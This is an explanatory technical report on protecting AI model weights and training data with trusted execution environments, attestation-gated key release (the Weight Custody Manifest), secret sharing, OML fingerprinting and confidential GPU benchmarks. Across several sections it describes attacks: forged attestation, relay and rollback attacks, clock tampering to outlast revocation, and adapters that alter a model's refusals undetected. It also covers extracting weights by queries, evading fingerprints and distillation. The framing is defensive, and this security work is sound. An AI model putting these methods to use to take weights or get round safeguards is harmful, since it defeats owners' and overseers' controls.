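# Privacy-enhancing technologies for controlling access to AI model weights, training data and training runs

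## Which assets are controlled, and by what means

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let people use data or a model for an agreed purpose while limiting what anyone else learns. Most grew out of work on personal data such as medical records. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) proposed applying them to artificial intelligence, where an owner may want to protect a model as much as personal data.

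This report covers three assets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a readable copy can run, copy and retrain the model. Training data are the text, images or records from which the model learns those numbers. A training run is the process of running particular code on particular data and chips, often for weeks, and saving intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints. The main worry about weights and data is that they will leak, since both are files. Because a run is an event, most questions about it concern evidence of which data went in, how much computation it used, and whether the resulting model is the one the developer declared.

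Suppose a hospital has twenty years of patient records and a developer has a medical model. The developer wants to train the model on the records, and the hospital wants to test the model on its own cases before using it. Neither wants to hand over what it has, because the hospital owes its patients confidentiality and the developer would lose its product if it gave up the weights. The work would probably run on a third party's cloud computers, which neither of them controls.

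### Seven permissions

The phrase "has access" covers at least seven different permissions, whether it describes the hospital's access to the model or the developer's access to the records.

| Permission | Over the developer's model | Over the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See the weights themselves | See individual records |
| Copy | Keep the weights on another machine | Keep the records on another machine |
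| Query | Send a case, receive an answer | Ask for a statistic, receive a number |
| Fine-tune | Adjust the model with further training | Use the records to adjust an existing model |
| Train on | Use the model's answers to build a new model | Use the records to build a new model |
| Evaluate | Measure how well the model does on test cases | Measure a model against records it has never seen |
| Withdraw | The developer ends the hospital's use | The hospital ends the developer's use |

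The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of access to models. At the lowest level, users have no access. The next four levels successively let them use the model through an application, send it requests from their own code, fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and download the weights. The last two levels add training data and code, with and without restrictions on use. A developer that hosts the model can grant these permissions separately, but anyone who downloads the weights can read and copy them, and can query, fine-tune and evaluate the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer loses over each downloaded copy, including monitoring, rate limits, safeguard updates and the ability to revoke access.

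Hosting keeps those powers with the developer, but the hospital then has to send patients' records to the developer's servers and trust the developer about which model answered. If the developer ships the weights instead, the records stay at the hospital, but the developer loses control of the weights. PETs are meant to protect both parties at once.

### What contracts and access lists leave open

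The usual controls are a contract, which states what a recipient may do, and an access list, which names the accounts that may open a file. Both become weaker once someone has a copy, because no technical limit then applies to what they do with it, though a court may punish them later. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the copy problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*.

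UK Biobank, a British charity that supplies researchers with health data on about half a million volunteers, relied on both controls. In April 2026 it learned that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The data contained no names or addresses but described individual participants. UK Biobank (2026) traced three listings to projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. In one case a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had borrowed a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale. In another a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The institutions had signed agreements forbidding this, and the access list had admitted only registered accounts. Since mid-2024 nearly all researchers had had to work on the charity's cloud platform instead of downloading records, but they could still download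 results, and no check established whether a "results" file contained participants' records.

The evidence about what happened to the data was weak, as was enforcement. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but its investigators acknowledge that they had limited opportunity to verify this independently. Older copies are a harder problem. Researchers had been downloading data since 2012 under a promise to delete them when their projects ended, and the charity now has to collect and audit confirmations of deletion. Even an audit that finds no forgotten copies cannot show that none exist. An earlier sign of trouble came in 2022, when UK Biobank found participant data on a public code repository.

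The remedies combine law, vetting and engineering. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) describes a staged reopening of UK Biobank's platform, with closer checks on researchers' identities and institutions' data management. The platform will also screen the files users export. UK Biobank is building an automated check because it estimates that checking the files of nearly five thousand monthly users by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude more broadly that oversight must continue after a committee has approved access, and that technical safeguards need an institution accountable for what happens to the data afterwards.

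The legal basis for controlling weights is even weaker. Common open-source licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), there is no settled precedent on whether weights qualify for copyright, but they are less likely to qualify than source code. A private contract between the hospital and the developer would avoid this problem, but it would not bind someone who stole the weights, and it would give patients and regulators nothing to inspect.

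### Verifiable and fine-grained control

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) fully specifies who can verify what, and from which evidence. Protected hardware computes a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change, and signs a statement linking that hash to the inputs and the output. The parties, or an outside regulator, can check the signature and compare the hashes with values that the owners published earlier. This confirms that the model produced the output from those inputs, but not that the model is any good. However, to save time the system hashes the weights only once, at start-up, so the statement about a later answer depends on the hardware having kept the weights unchanged since then.

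Control is fine-grained when permission can differ by party, purpose, software version, time or record. The hospital might let one developer run version 3.1 of a training program on chest scans until the end of June, excluding patients who have objected. Software can enforce most of these conditions directly. Purpose is harder, because a machine can only enforce a purpose written as a program. "Compute the mean weight of newborns" can be written that way, but for "research that benefits patients", a person has to read the program and judge whether it fits the purpose before it runs.

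### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues offer a vocabulary for analyzing such arrangements. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. Their framework has five components, each addressing a different concern of the hospital or the developer.

- Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it. The developer's model could analyse a scan that the developer cannot view.
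- Output privacy stops the recipient of a result from working backwards to the inputs. A model trained on the records should not recite a patient's history.
- Input verification shows that the inputs come from where they should. The developer may want proof that the records are real hospital records, and the hospital that the model is the one an auditor examined.
- Output verification shows that the computation ran as agreed, without letting the checker see everything that went into it.
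- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. The hospital and the developer might both have to approve any new version of the software, much as two keys open a safe-deposit box.

Three of these guarantees are easy to confuse: hiding an input, limiting what an output reveals, and proving that a computation was correct. A system can provide any one of them without the others. If the hospital encrypts a scan and the developer's server analyses it in encrypted form, the scan stays hidden, but the server may have run a cheaper model than the one the developer advertised. If ten hospitals train a model together without showing each other any records, the finished model may still have memorised rare patients. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025) describes membership inference attacks, which test whether a given person's record was in the training set, and notes that members of minorities are easy targets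 because models tend to memorise rare cases. Even a valid proof that a certain model produced a certain diagnosis does not hide any data from the company that ran the model.

The framework also describes recurring problems in sharing information. The bundling problem is that sharing one useful fact also reveals others, as when a driver's licence shows a home address to someone who only needs an age. Bluemke and colleagues add the edit problem, which is that the recipient of an audited model cannot tell whether somebody altered it after the audit. A trusted inspector could help with both, but would see everything and need an inspector too, which is the recursive oversight problem. Technical output verification eases this problem by letting an auditor learn a test's result without holding the data. Even with these safeguards, the agreed flow of information may be harmful. Trask and colleagues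 give the example of a company that trains an algorithm on perfectly encrypted user data and then uses what it learns to manipulate those users.

### The technologies

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, whose memory the hardware isolates and encrypts to protect it from the machine's operator. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs to protect data and weights while they are in use. Ordinary encryption protects stored files and network traffic, but it can't protect weights during computation because the processor has to decrypt them first. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), TEE protection on current servers covers the main processor, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI computation, and the links between them.

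The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A TEE removes the cloud company's operating system and administrators from that base, but the chip maker, the chip's firmware and the program running inside the TEE remain. That program can still leak everything if it is badly written.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, recorded by hardware, of the software loaded into a TEE. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement that reports this measurement to a remote party. Anyone who trusts the chip maker's signing keys can use it to verify which software started. Attestation does not itself conceal anything. It also does not show that the software is free of faults, so someone must have examined the program whose hash is reported.

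A key broker releases a decryption key only to a workload whose attestation meets a stated policy. The developer could send encrypted weights to a server inside the hospital, which could not decrypt them until the broker approved its software. This hides the weights from the hospital's administrators, but everyone must trust whoever runs the broker and whoever can change its policy.

Commitments need no special hardware, and their users have to trust only the mathematics. A commitment is a short value, such as a hash, that fixes data or weights without revealing them. The hospital could publish a commitment to its test questions before the developer submits a model, and later prove that it had not changed them. If the data are easy to guess, an outsider can hash each guess and compare the result with the commitment, so the committing party mixes in a random secret.

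A zero-knowledge proof (ZKP) proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. After committing to its weights, the developer could prove that a diagnosis came from those weights without showing them. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that whoever constructs the proof must hold all the secret data in readable form. The proof therefore hides the developer's weights from the hospital, but a developer who computes on the hospital's scan can still read it.

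Secure multi-party computation (MPC) fills that gap by letting several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input hidden, usually by splitting the inputs into random-looking shares. The hospital would get its diagnosis without seeing the weights, and the developer would not see the scan. The parties must trust that no more than a certain number of them, which depends on the protocol, will collude. Outsiders get no proof that the computation was correct, although Allen and colleagues describe a hybrid in which the parties jointly produce a ZKP.

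Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital can encrypt a scan and send it to a model developer's server, which runs the model on the encrypted scan and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can decrypt. The scan stays hidden from the server as long as the encryption is mathematically sound and the hospital keeps its key safe, but HE alone does not prove which model the server ran. Oualha explains that engineers must replace some steps of a neural network with polynomials, because HE cannot evaluate those steps directly, and that they use HE more for running models than for training them.

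Federated learning trains a model without collecting the training data in one place. If several hospitals train a model together, for example, each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. A malicious server can sometimes extract sensitive details from these changes, and in the basic version every hospital receives the current weights. The method also does not prove that participants trained honestly.

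Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation outputs. Engineers enforce it by adding calibrated random noise, usually during training, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. DP limits what a finished model reveals about any one person, but it does not hide the records from whoever runs the training. Outsiders also have to trust that party to have added the noise, unless they can verify it with another technology.

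These tools differ as sharply in speed as in what they guarantee. Allen and colleagues report that confidential computing slows a language model with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) by less than 7%, and larger models by almost nothing. For MPC, they cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token, a word or piece of a word, from a model with 7 billion parameters. For ZKPs, they cite proving times of about a minute for networks with only 18 million parameters. These gaps explain why many designs are built around a TEE and add cryptography where the hardware's guarantees are too weak. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) similarly says that PETs "are not silver bullets" and that combining them can offset their individual limits.

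### Four adversaries

Whether any of these guarantees is worth having depends on who is trying to defeat it.

A curious cloud operator runs the machines and follows the agreed procedure, but reads whatever it can. In the hospital example, it could copy both the records and the weights from memory. TEEs are the most direct defence against this adversary. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), they are attractive for AI because they protect weights from the cloud operator and users' inputs from the model's provider at the same time. Server TEEs defend against an operator who attacks through software, but not against someone who opens the machine and attaches instruments to it, so customers still rely on the cloud company to guard its buildings.

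A dishonest customer with permission to query a model may try to imitate it by training another model on its answers. Encryption cannot prevent this, since the customer is entitled to the answers, so the usual defences are rate limits and monitoring. If part of the computation runs on the customer's side, the customer may also try to recover the weights. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) analyses such a case. The secret is a square matrix of weights *W* with *d* rows. The customer sees a matrix *M* with only *m* rows, where *m* is smaller than *d*, and the product *MW*. Adding to *W* any matrix that *M* multiplies to zero leaves the product unchanged, so infinitely many candidates fit what the customer has seen. The customer therefore cannot recover *W* exactly, but may still learn something about it, and could solve for it after gathering *d* independent rows. For this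 reason, the design also uses attestation to stop the customer from altering the software and probing for more information. Attestation identifies programs rather than people, so it would not have detected the borrowed logins at UK Biobank.

A dishonest developer controls the model and much of the evidence about it. It might submit one model to an auditor and deploy another, train on records outside the agreed purpose, or understate the size of a run. Keeping data secret doesn't prevent this and can even help the developer, because it hides misconduct as well as trade secrets. The hospital and the regulator need the developer to make commitments before it knows what they will ask. They also need proofs or attestations that link its later behaviour to those commitments.

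The last adversary is a state with physical access to machines and influence over chip makers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of securing AI. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states came first in importance, and confidential computing came fourth. Confidential computing is weakest against this adversary. Allen and colleagues observe that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a spy agency and a manufacturer from jointly producing valid signatures for a TEE that does not exist. That would not necessarily expose data inside a genuine TEE already running, but it could cause a key broker to send the developer's decryption key to the agency. MPC, HE and ZKPs do not depend on a manufacturer's signature, but a state can obtain the weights in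 other ways. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who took American technology jobs under stolen identities, and an employee with the right permissions can copy the weights from the developer's own machines before any protocol hides them.

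## Model weights that decrypt only on approved hardware: the Weight Custody Manifest

Banks, government agencies and law firms often have to keep certain records in their own buildings, and the hospital in the earlier example may have to as well. They cannot send those records to the cloud services where developers usually run their most capable models. They can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, but some developers will not release their best weights openly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has objected to the loss of control that open release involves, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

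On-premises deployment is a compromise in which the developer's closed model runs on servers in the customer's building. The developer and the customer then need protection from each other.

### Gemini and Claude in customers' data centres

In April 2025 Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a form of its cloud that runs in a customer's data centre, using NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and their confidential computing features. An air-gapped version, which has no connection to Google or the public internet, became generally available that August. NVIDIA said the hardware would stop others from viewing or changing a customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, and would let the model's owner guard against unauthorised access and tampering. NVIDIA was vaguer about the owner's protection, and did not explain in the announcement who holds the key to the weights,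 which software may receive it, or how anyone outside the two companies could check.

Anthropic's Claude models followed on 2 December 2026 through AWS AI Factories, a product from Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI's models are coming to the same product, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The customer supplies floor space and power, and AWS installs and runs the chips, network and storage. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) names the Turkish bank Akbank as an early adopter, for customer support and risk management.

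Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes in detail how customers' data is protected. The chips in the customer's data centre process all prompts and answers. AWS says nobody, including AWS, can access a customer's workloads on Nitro v7, the newest version of its hardware for isolating workloads. Amazon calls this Zero Operator Access. Model providers cannot see customers' content, and neither they nor AWS may train on it.

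There is much less information about the weights. Amazon states that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports Amazon's claim that Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic agreed to on-premises use, which suggests that the hardware also protects the weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no statement about who owns the weights on site or whether a customer could take them away, and no independent test of Zero Operator Access.

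"Operator" in that phrase means AWS staff. AWS also controls physical access to Amazon's own data centres, so a promise about its staff covers most of the people who could touch a machine there. In an AI Factory, however, the customer's employees can walk up to the rack. AWS's management of the servers still helps Anthropic, since the customer presumably has no administrator's login to the machines that hold the weights. Neither AWS nor Anthropic has explained publicly how the hardware would respond if a customer opened a server. Both companies may have good answers, and developers have reasons not to publish their defences in full, but outsiders have to take the protection of the weights on trust.

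### How the manifest works

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a public specification for encrypting model weights so that they decrypt only on approved hardware. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, released it in September 2026 as a developer preview, with a software kit and a set of tests. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer." The format is meant for AI laboratories and for companies that have fine-tuned an open model on their own data and consider the result a trade secret.

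WCM is a form of attestation-gated key release, in which the customer holds the encrypted weights and a key broker controls the key. The encrypted file may be hundreds of gigabytes, but the key is only a few dozen bytes, so the parties can focus their precautions on the key. Siddique describes the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. For the hospital, it works as follows.

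1. The developer and a custodian, the organisation that runs the key broker, both sign a manifest. It identifies one particular set of weights and contains the release policy: the measurements of the serving programs that may use those weights, and the hardware evidence that a server must supply. (A serving program is the software that loads a model and answers requests.)
2. The hospital starts the serving program inside a TEE on its own server. The program generates a fresh pair of transport keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
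3. The program asks the broker for a challenge, a random value that the broker will accept only once.
4. The server's main processor signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the program's measurement and the public transport key. If the policy calls for a protected GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence as well.
5. The broker compares all of this with the manifest.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key so that only the private transport key can open it, and sends it to the hospital. The program decrypts the model key, and then the weights, inside protected memory.
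7. The program has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to do so, it must stop answering and erase the key.

Each of the broker's checks closes off a particular way of cheating.

| What the broker checks | What the hospital could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| The manifest is the one the broker already has on file | Write a more generous policy and sign it with its own keys |
| The attestation's certificates lead back to the chip maker | Imitate a protected chip in ordinary software |
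| The challenge is the one just issued | Replay an attestation recorded before the software changed |
| The measurement is on the approved list | Run a serving program that saves the weights to disk |
| The GPU evidence is valid, where required | Pair a protected processor with an unprotected GPU |
| Neither the hardware nor the approval has been revoked | Use a chip with a known flaw, or a withdrawn program |

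The transport key protects against relay attacks. Suppose an attacker inside the hospital runs the approved program on a genuine TEE, forwards its valid attestation to the broker, and intercepts the reply. Without step 6, the attacker would get the model key. But the attestation includes a public transport key whose matching private key never leaves the TEE, so the attacker gets only a message they cannot decrypt. The attacker cannot substitute another transport key, since that would invalidate the chip's signature.

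### One changed measurement

A measurement is a hash, so any edit to the program changes it completely. This happens whether the hospital's engineers add a line that copies the weights to a disk or correct a spelling mistake in an error message.

OPAQUE's public example creates a manifest, signs it with the keys of a developer and a custodian, and records the manifest's identity at the broker. The first request reports the approved measurement and receives the key. The second reports a different measurement, representing a modified serving program, and the broker refuses it, reporting that the measurement is not among those accepted. Both requests use the same manifest, each with a fresh challenge.

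Because of this strictness, the broker does not recognize the program after a security patch, so the developer and the custodian must approve each new version before the hospital installs it. If they are slow, the hospital has to choose between running software with a known flaw and having no model. If they approve new versions without removing old ones, the hospital can go back to a flawed version and the broker will still release the key.

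The developer also needs to know which source code a measurement corresponds to. Two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files, because compilers record details such as dates and folder names. OPAQUE says two independent builds of its kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, as Pogorelec reports. Identical builds let an outside reviewer read the source, compile it, and confirm that it produces the expected files. The developer's serving program would also need to build identically for a reviewer to connect its source code with the measurement in a manifest.

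### What OPAQUE tested

OPAQUE reports that it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is evidence that the protocol works with real chips from all three makers, but it is the company's own account. The tests also used machines in well-guarded commercial data centres, whereas WCM is mainly for machines in the customer's own data centres.

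The publicly downloadable version tests less. Its introductory example runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder for the model key. It loads no weights and uses no TEE. The accompanying test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the program's behavior after release, and the record of which models derive from which. The reference software passes all 91, but these cases also use made-up CPU certificates and omit the cryptographic checking of GPU evidence.

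Passing the suite is still useful to a company that writes its own broker, because a mistake in the release logic would expose the key even if the hardware were secure. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the result as a self-test, not independent certification. A developer who wanted to rely on WCM would have to repeat the exchange on the servers it planned to use and try to break it there.

### Splitting the key among several approvers

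The two signatures on a manifest control who can set the release policy, but not who can read the model key where the broker stores it. A corrupt administrator at the custodian could ignore the manifest, copy the key and sell it to the hospital, which already has the encrypted file. The hospital would then have the key without having to pass attestation.

Threshold key release reduces this risk by dividing the key among several approvers, so that no single approver has it. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

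Suppose the secret key is the number 7 and any two of three approvers should be able to release it. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

*y* = 7 + 3*x*.

The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. The first approver receives the height at *x* = 1, which is 10. The second receives the height at *x* = 2, which is 13, and the third receives the height at *x* = 3, which is 16. The developer then destroys the equation.

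Any two approvers can rebuild the line and find the secret. The first and second see the line rise from 10 to 13 in one step, so the slope is 3, and one step back from 10 gives the secret, 7. The first and third see a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same slope and secret. The second and third also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from 13 gives 7.

A single approver should learn nothing about the secret, but with ordinary whole numbers one share can reveal something about it. The second approver holds 13, which equals the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret must be odd. Real systems avoid such leaks by calculating with remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 17, the three shares are still 10, 13 and 16, but every possible secret from 0 to 16 now fits the second approver's share with exactly one slope, so all seventeen remain equally likely. For example,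 if the secret were 8, the slope would be 11, because 8 + 2 × 11 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. For a threshold of three approvers, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds need curves of higher degree.

Where the key shares are combined matters as much as how they were divided. If the approvers send them to one office, that office has the whole key. It is better to have three brokers each check the server's attestation independently and encrypt their share to the transport key, so that the shares are combined only inside the approved program. A thief would then have to corrupt two brokers, and the hospital could still start its model if one broker were out of service.

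If the three approvers are the developer, the hospital and a regulator, the hospital and the regulator can assemble the key without the developer. A developer worried about theft by customers would give the hospital no share, and might prefer that the other two approvers have no business with each other. It could also require all three shares, so that any approver could block a release. Losing one share would then make the key unrecoverable unless the developer had kept a copy, which could also be stolen.

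### Whether revocation reaches a key in use

Once the shares are combined, or a single broker has sent the key, the server has what it needs to run the model, and refusing its later requests does not take that away. WCM therefore makes authorisation expire, and revocation means declining to renew it.

The delay depends on the renewal interval. If the policy requires hourly renewal and the developer revokes permission one minute after a renewal, the hospital can keep using the model for another 59 minutes. A shorter interval reduces the delay, but then a brief network failure can interrupt a service that doctors may depend on. The program also needs a source of time that the hospital cannot alter. The hospital controls the machine, and if it can slow the clock that the program reads, it can use the model for more than an hour without renewing.

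Agentic AI Foundation warns that marking a key as deleted in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory. Copies can survive in places the programmer did not think of. The decrypted weights are also in memory, spread over one or more GPUs. A thorough implementation would have to clear them too, since anyone who has the readable weights no longer needs the key.

All this assumes that the approved program still controls the key. If somebody has extracted the key from the hardware, revocation achieves nothing, because the encrypted file is on the hospital's disks and the same key will still open it in ten years. The developer may not find out because, as Pogorelec notes, a signature is valid whether the key is still under the chip's control or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have carried out physical attacks on confidential computing chips,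 and does not claim to have solved the problem.

In the commercial offers, how much of this is possible depends on the network connection. According to AWS, an AI Factory connects to one of its regional clouds over Amazon's own network. AWS also operates the equipment, so it could probably end a customer's service quickly. An air-gapped Gemini server cannot contact an outside broker every hour. The developer would have to place a broker inside the isolated network, where the customer could tamper with it, or issue long-lasting permissions that someone carries in by hand. It is therefore hardest to withdraw a model from the customers who worry most about outside interference.

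Revocation is a risk for the customer. Cornelißen points out that the customer of an AI Factory has no say if the terms of use change, the provider retires a model or a government bans its export. A hospital that builds its diagnostic work around a revocable model may want a contract that limits the grounds for revocation, or a share of the key so that it can help block a revocation.

### Making approved software fine-tune or export

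Attestation does not remove an approved export function from an application, as Agentic AI Foundation points out, so the protection depends on how well somebody reviewed the program. Serving programs are large, and a reviewer looking for ways the weights could get out would have to check debugging tools, crash reports that contain a copy of memory, and backup features, as well as anything labelled "export".

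Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty less obviously. The developer might approve a program meant only to answer questions, but many serving programs can also load adapters, small files of extra weights that alter how a model behaves. If the approved program accepts adapters and the measurement does not cover them, the hospital could change the model's behaviour, including its refusals of dangerous requests, without changing the measurement. The developer can remove the feature or make the program accept only adapters that the developer has signed. WCM's record of derived models helps the parties keep track of legitimate versions, but it would not restrain someone who had obtained readable weights.

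The remaining way to steal the weights is to exploit a programming error. A hospital employee might find a request that makes the approved program run the employee's own commands. The measurement would still match, because the hardware took it at start-up. Limiting what can leave the TEE slows such an attack. A model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and a long written answer takes up about 5 kilobytes. An attacker who could extract the weights only as answers would need 40 million such answers. The limit has to sit in a separate protected component, because an attacker who has taken over the serving program can switch off any limit inside it.

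### What a permitted user learns by asking

A customer who does not tamper with the hardware can still learn a great deal about a model from its answers. Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or a working equivalent, through queries. For very simple models, this takes only school algebra. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk as 2*a* + 5*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are two test results. Entering 0 for both gives the constant, 1. Entering 1 and 0 gives 3, so the first weight is 2, and entering 0 and 1 gives 6, so the second is 5. These three queries recover the whole model, and in general *d* + 1 queries are enough to recover a model of this kind with *d* inputs.

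An attack this simple can't recover a whole large language model, but it can recover part of one. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *h* may be only a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* patterns, and someone who collects more than *h* complete lists can work out both *h* and the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's public interface and recovered the final layer of two small models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack needs detailed scores, so developers can hinder it by returning only text. It also recovers only the last layer, which is a small part of the model.

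Distillation, which means training another model to imitate the original model's answers, is a greater commercial threat. The new model doesn't need the same weights or design, and it can be useful without matching the original at everything. According to Axios, Trump administration officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models. Distillation is a way to do that without stealing the weights.

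On-premises deployment makes distillation harder to notice. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for accounts that send suspicious numbers of systematic questions. In an AI Factory, the model provider cannot see the customer's content, which is one of the product's main attractions. The customer also has the machines to itself, and a server that runs continuously at 1,000 tokens a second generates about 86 million tokens a day, or more than 31 billion a year.

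The developer can recover some control by putting limits in the approved program. The program might cap the number of answers per day, or report totals without any text. It could also look for signs of distillation inside the TEE and send out only an alarm. The hospital would then be entitled to inspect the program, because a detector that reads every prompt could also leak patients' records. None of these measures can identify the purpose of an ordinary question. A hospital that asks about ten thousand scans may be treating patients, building a training set, or using the same answers for both.

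### OML: detecting misuse after release

WCM tries to keep the weights unreadable. OML (open, monetizable and loyal), a 2024 proposal, starts from the idea that anyone should be able to download a model and run it locally while its owner controls each use. "Open" means that anyone can access the file, though they may not be able to read the original weights. "Monetizable" means that the owner can charge for each input, and "loyal" means that the model can be used only in ways its owner permits.

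In the ideal version, a user who wants an answer sends the owner a hash of the question. The owner signs the hash, without being able to read the question from it, and perhaps charges a fee. The converted model gives a good answer only when the question comes with a valid signature. But the user has the whole program, so if the permission check is a separate step, the user can find it and delete it. OML's variants differ in how they try to prevent this.

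| Variant | Effect | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation: scrambling the program so that the check is hard to find and remove | Prevents misuse for a time | Nobody with the file succeeds in unscrambling it |
| TEE: running the check and the model inside protected hardware | Prevents misuse | The chip, its maker and the approved program are sound, as in WCM |
| Cryptography: computing on encrypted weights | Prevents misuse | The mathematics is sound, keyholders enforce the rules, and users accept very slow answers |
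| Fingerprinting: hiding secret responses in the model | Detects some misuse afterwards | The owner can question the suspect model, the fingerprints survive, and a penalty is available |

Only the obfuscated version prevents misuse with ordinary software at ordinary speed, and its security rests on a guess about how much effort an attacker will make. The first practical design, OML 1.0, uses fingerprinting. Before releasing a copy, the owner trains it to give particular odd responses to secret prompts. One hospital's copy might answer a meaningless string with "heron", and another's with "granite". The owner also requires a deposit from users, which they lose if caught breaking the terms.

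When the owner suspects that an online service is running a leaked copy, the owner sends that service the secret questions. If an unrelated model would give each expected response by chance once in a thousand tries, and the chances are independent, it would match all three responses once in a billion tries. Three matches are therefore strong evidence that the service is running a leaked copy, and they also identify the customer whose copy leaked.

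The owner can put its secret questions only to services it can reach, so it cannot test an unauthorised copy that a hospital runs on a private network. Each test also reveals some of the questions to the operator of the suspect service, who can then block them, so the owner needs a large supply. Further training may weaken the fingerprints. Two customers can also compare their copies, look for questions that the copies answer differently, and suppress those. A recipient of an OML 1.0 model has readable weights and can copy or fine-tune them at any time. The deposit gives the recipient a reason not to, provided it is worth more than the model.

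A developer could fingerprint each customer's copy before encrypting it under a WCM policy. If someone extracted the weights from a hospital's server and offered them as a public service, the fingerprints might show which server they came from. The fingerprints would do little against distillation, because the customer's ordinary questions and answers used to train the new model may not include the secret ones.

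## What protected GPUs cost: a paired benchmark on NVIDIA Blackwell

The Weight Custody Manifest releases a key only to a server that runs the model inside protected hardware, so the hospital has to accept whatever speed that hardware allows. If protection cut a server's output by a third, the hospital would need 50% more servers to do the same work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Daniyal Khan, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, measures this slowdown in detail. All three work for Confidential, which sells software and cloud services for running AI inside TEEs, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

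The benchmark ran each workload twice on the same server, with the same disks and eight B200 GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. One run used the GPUs' confidential mode and a TEE, a virtual machine protected by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and the other used an ordinary virtual machine. This pairing rules out differences between machines, but it measures only the combined performance overhead of protecting the CPU and the GPUs. Most of the serving results come from a single run in each mode and can vary by about two percentage points by chance. In one pair, the protected server was 2.4% faster. The benchmark repeated its main serving measurements five times in each mode.

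### Where encryption slows a GPU

A GPU keeps the model's weights in its own memory. Confidential mode blocks outside access to that memory but doesn't encrypt it, so arithmetic on weights already there runs at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that large matrix multiplications on the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which also sells confidential computing. The slowdowns occur when data or commands move from one chip to another.

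The first slowdown is in the link between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU cannot read the CPU's protected memory directly, so the CPU encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. On the B200 server, this cut the transfer speed from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes a second. Models take much longer to load as a result, but the effect is minor afterwards because each new token requires transferring only a few kilobytes.

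Commands take the same encrypted route. The CPU sends the GPU kernel launches, each an instruction to run one function. According to Khan and colleagues, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each launch. Most of that time is spent preparing the transfer, and almost none on encryption.

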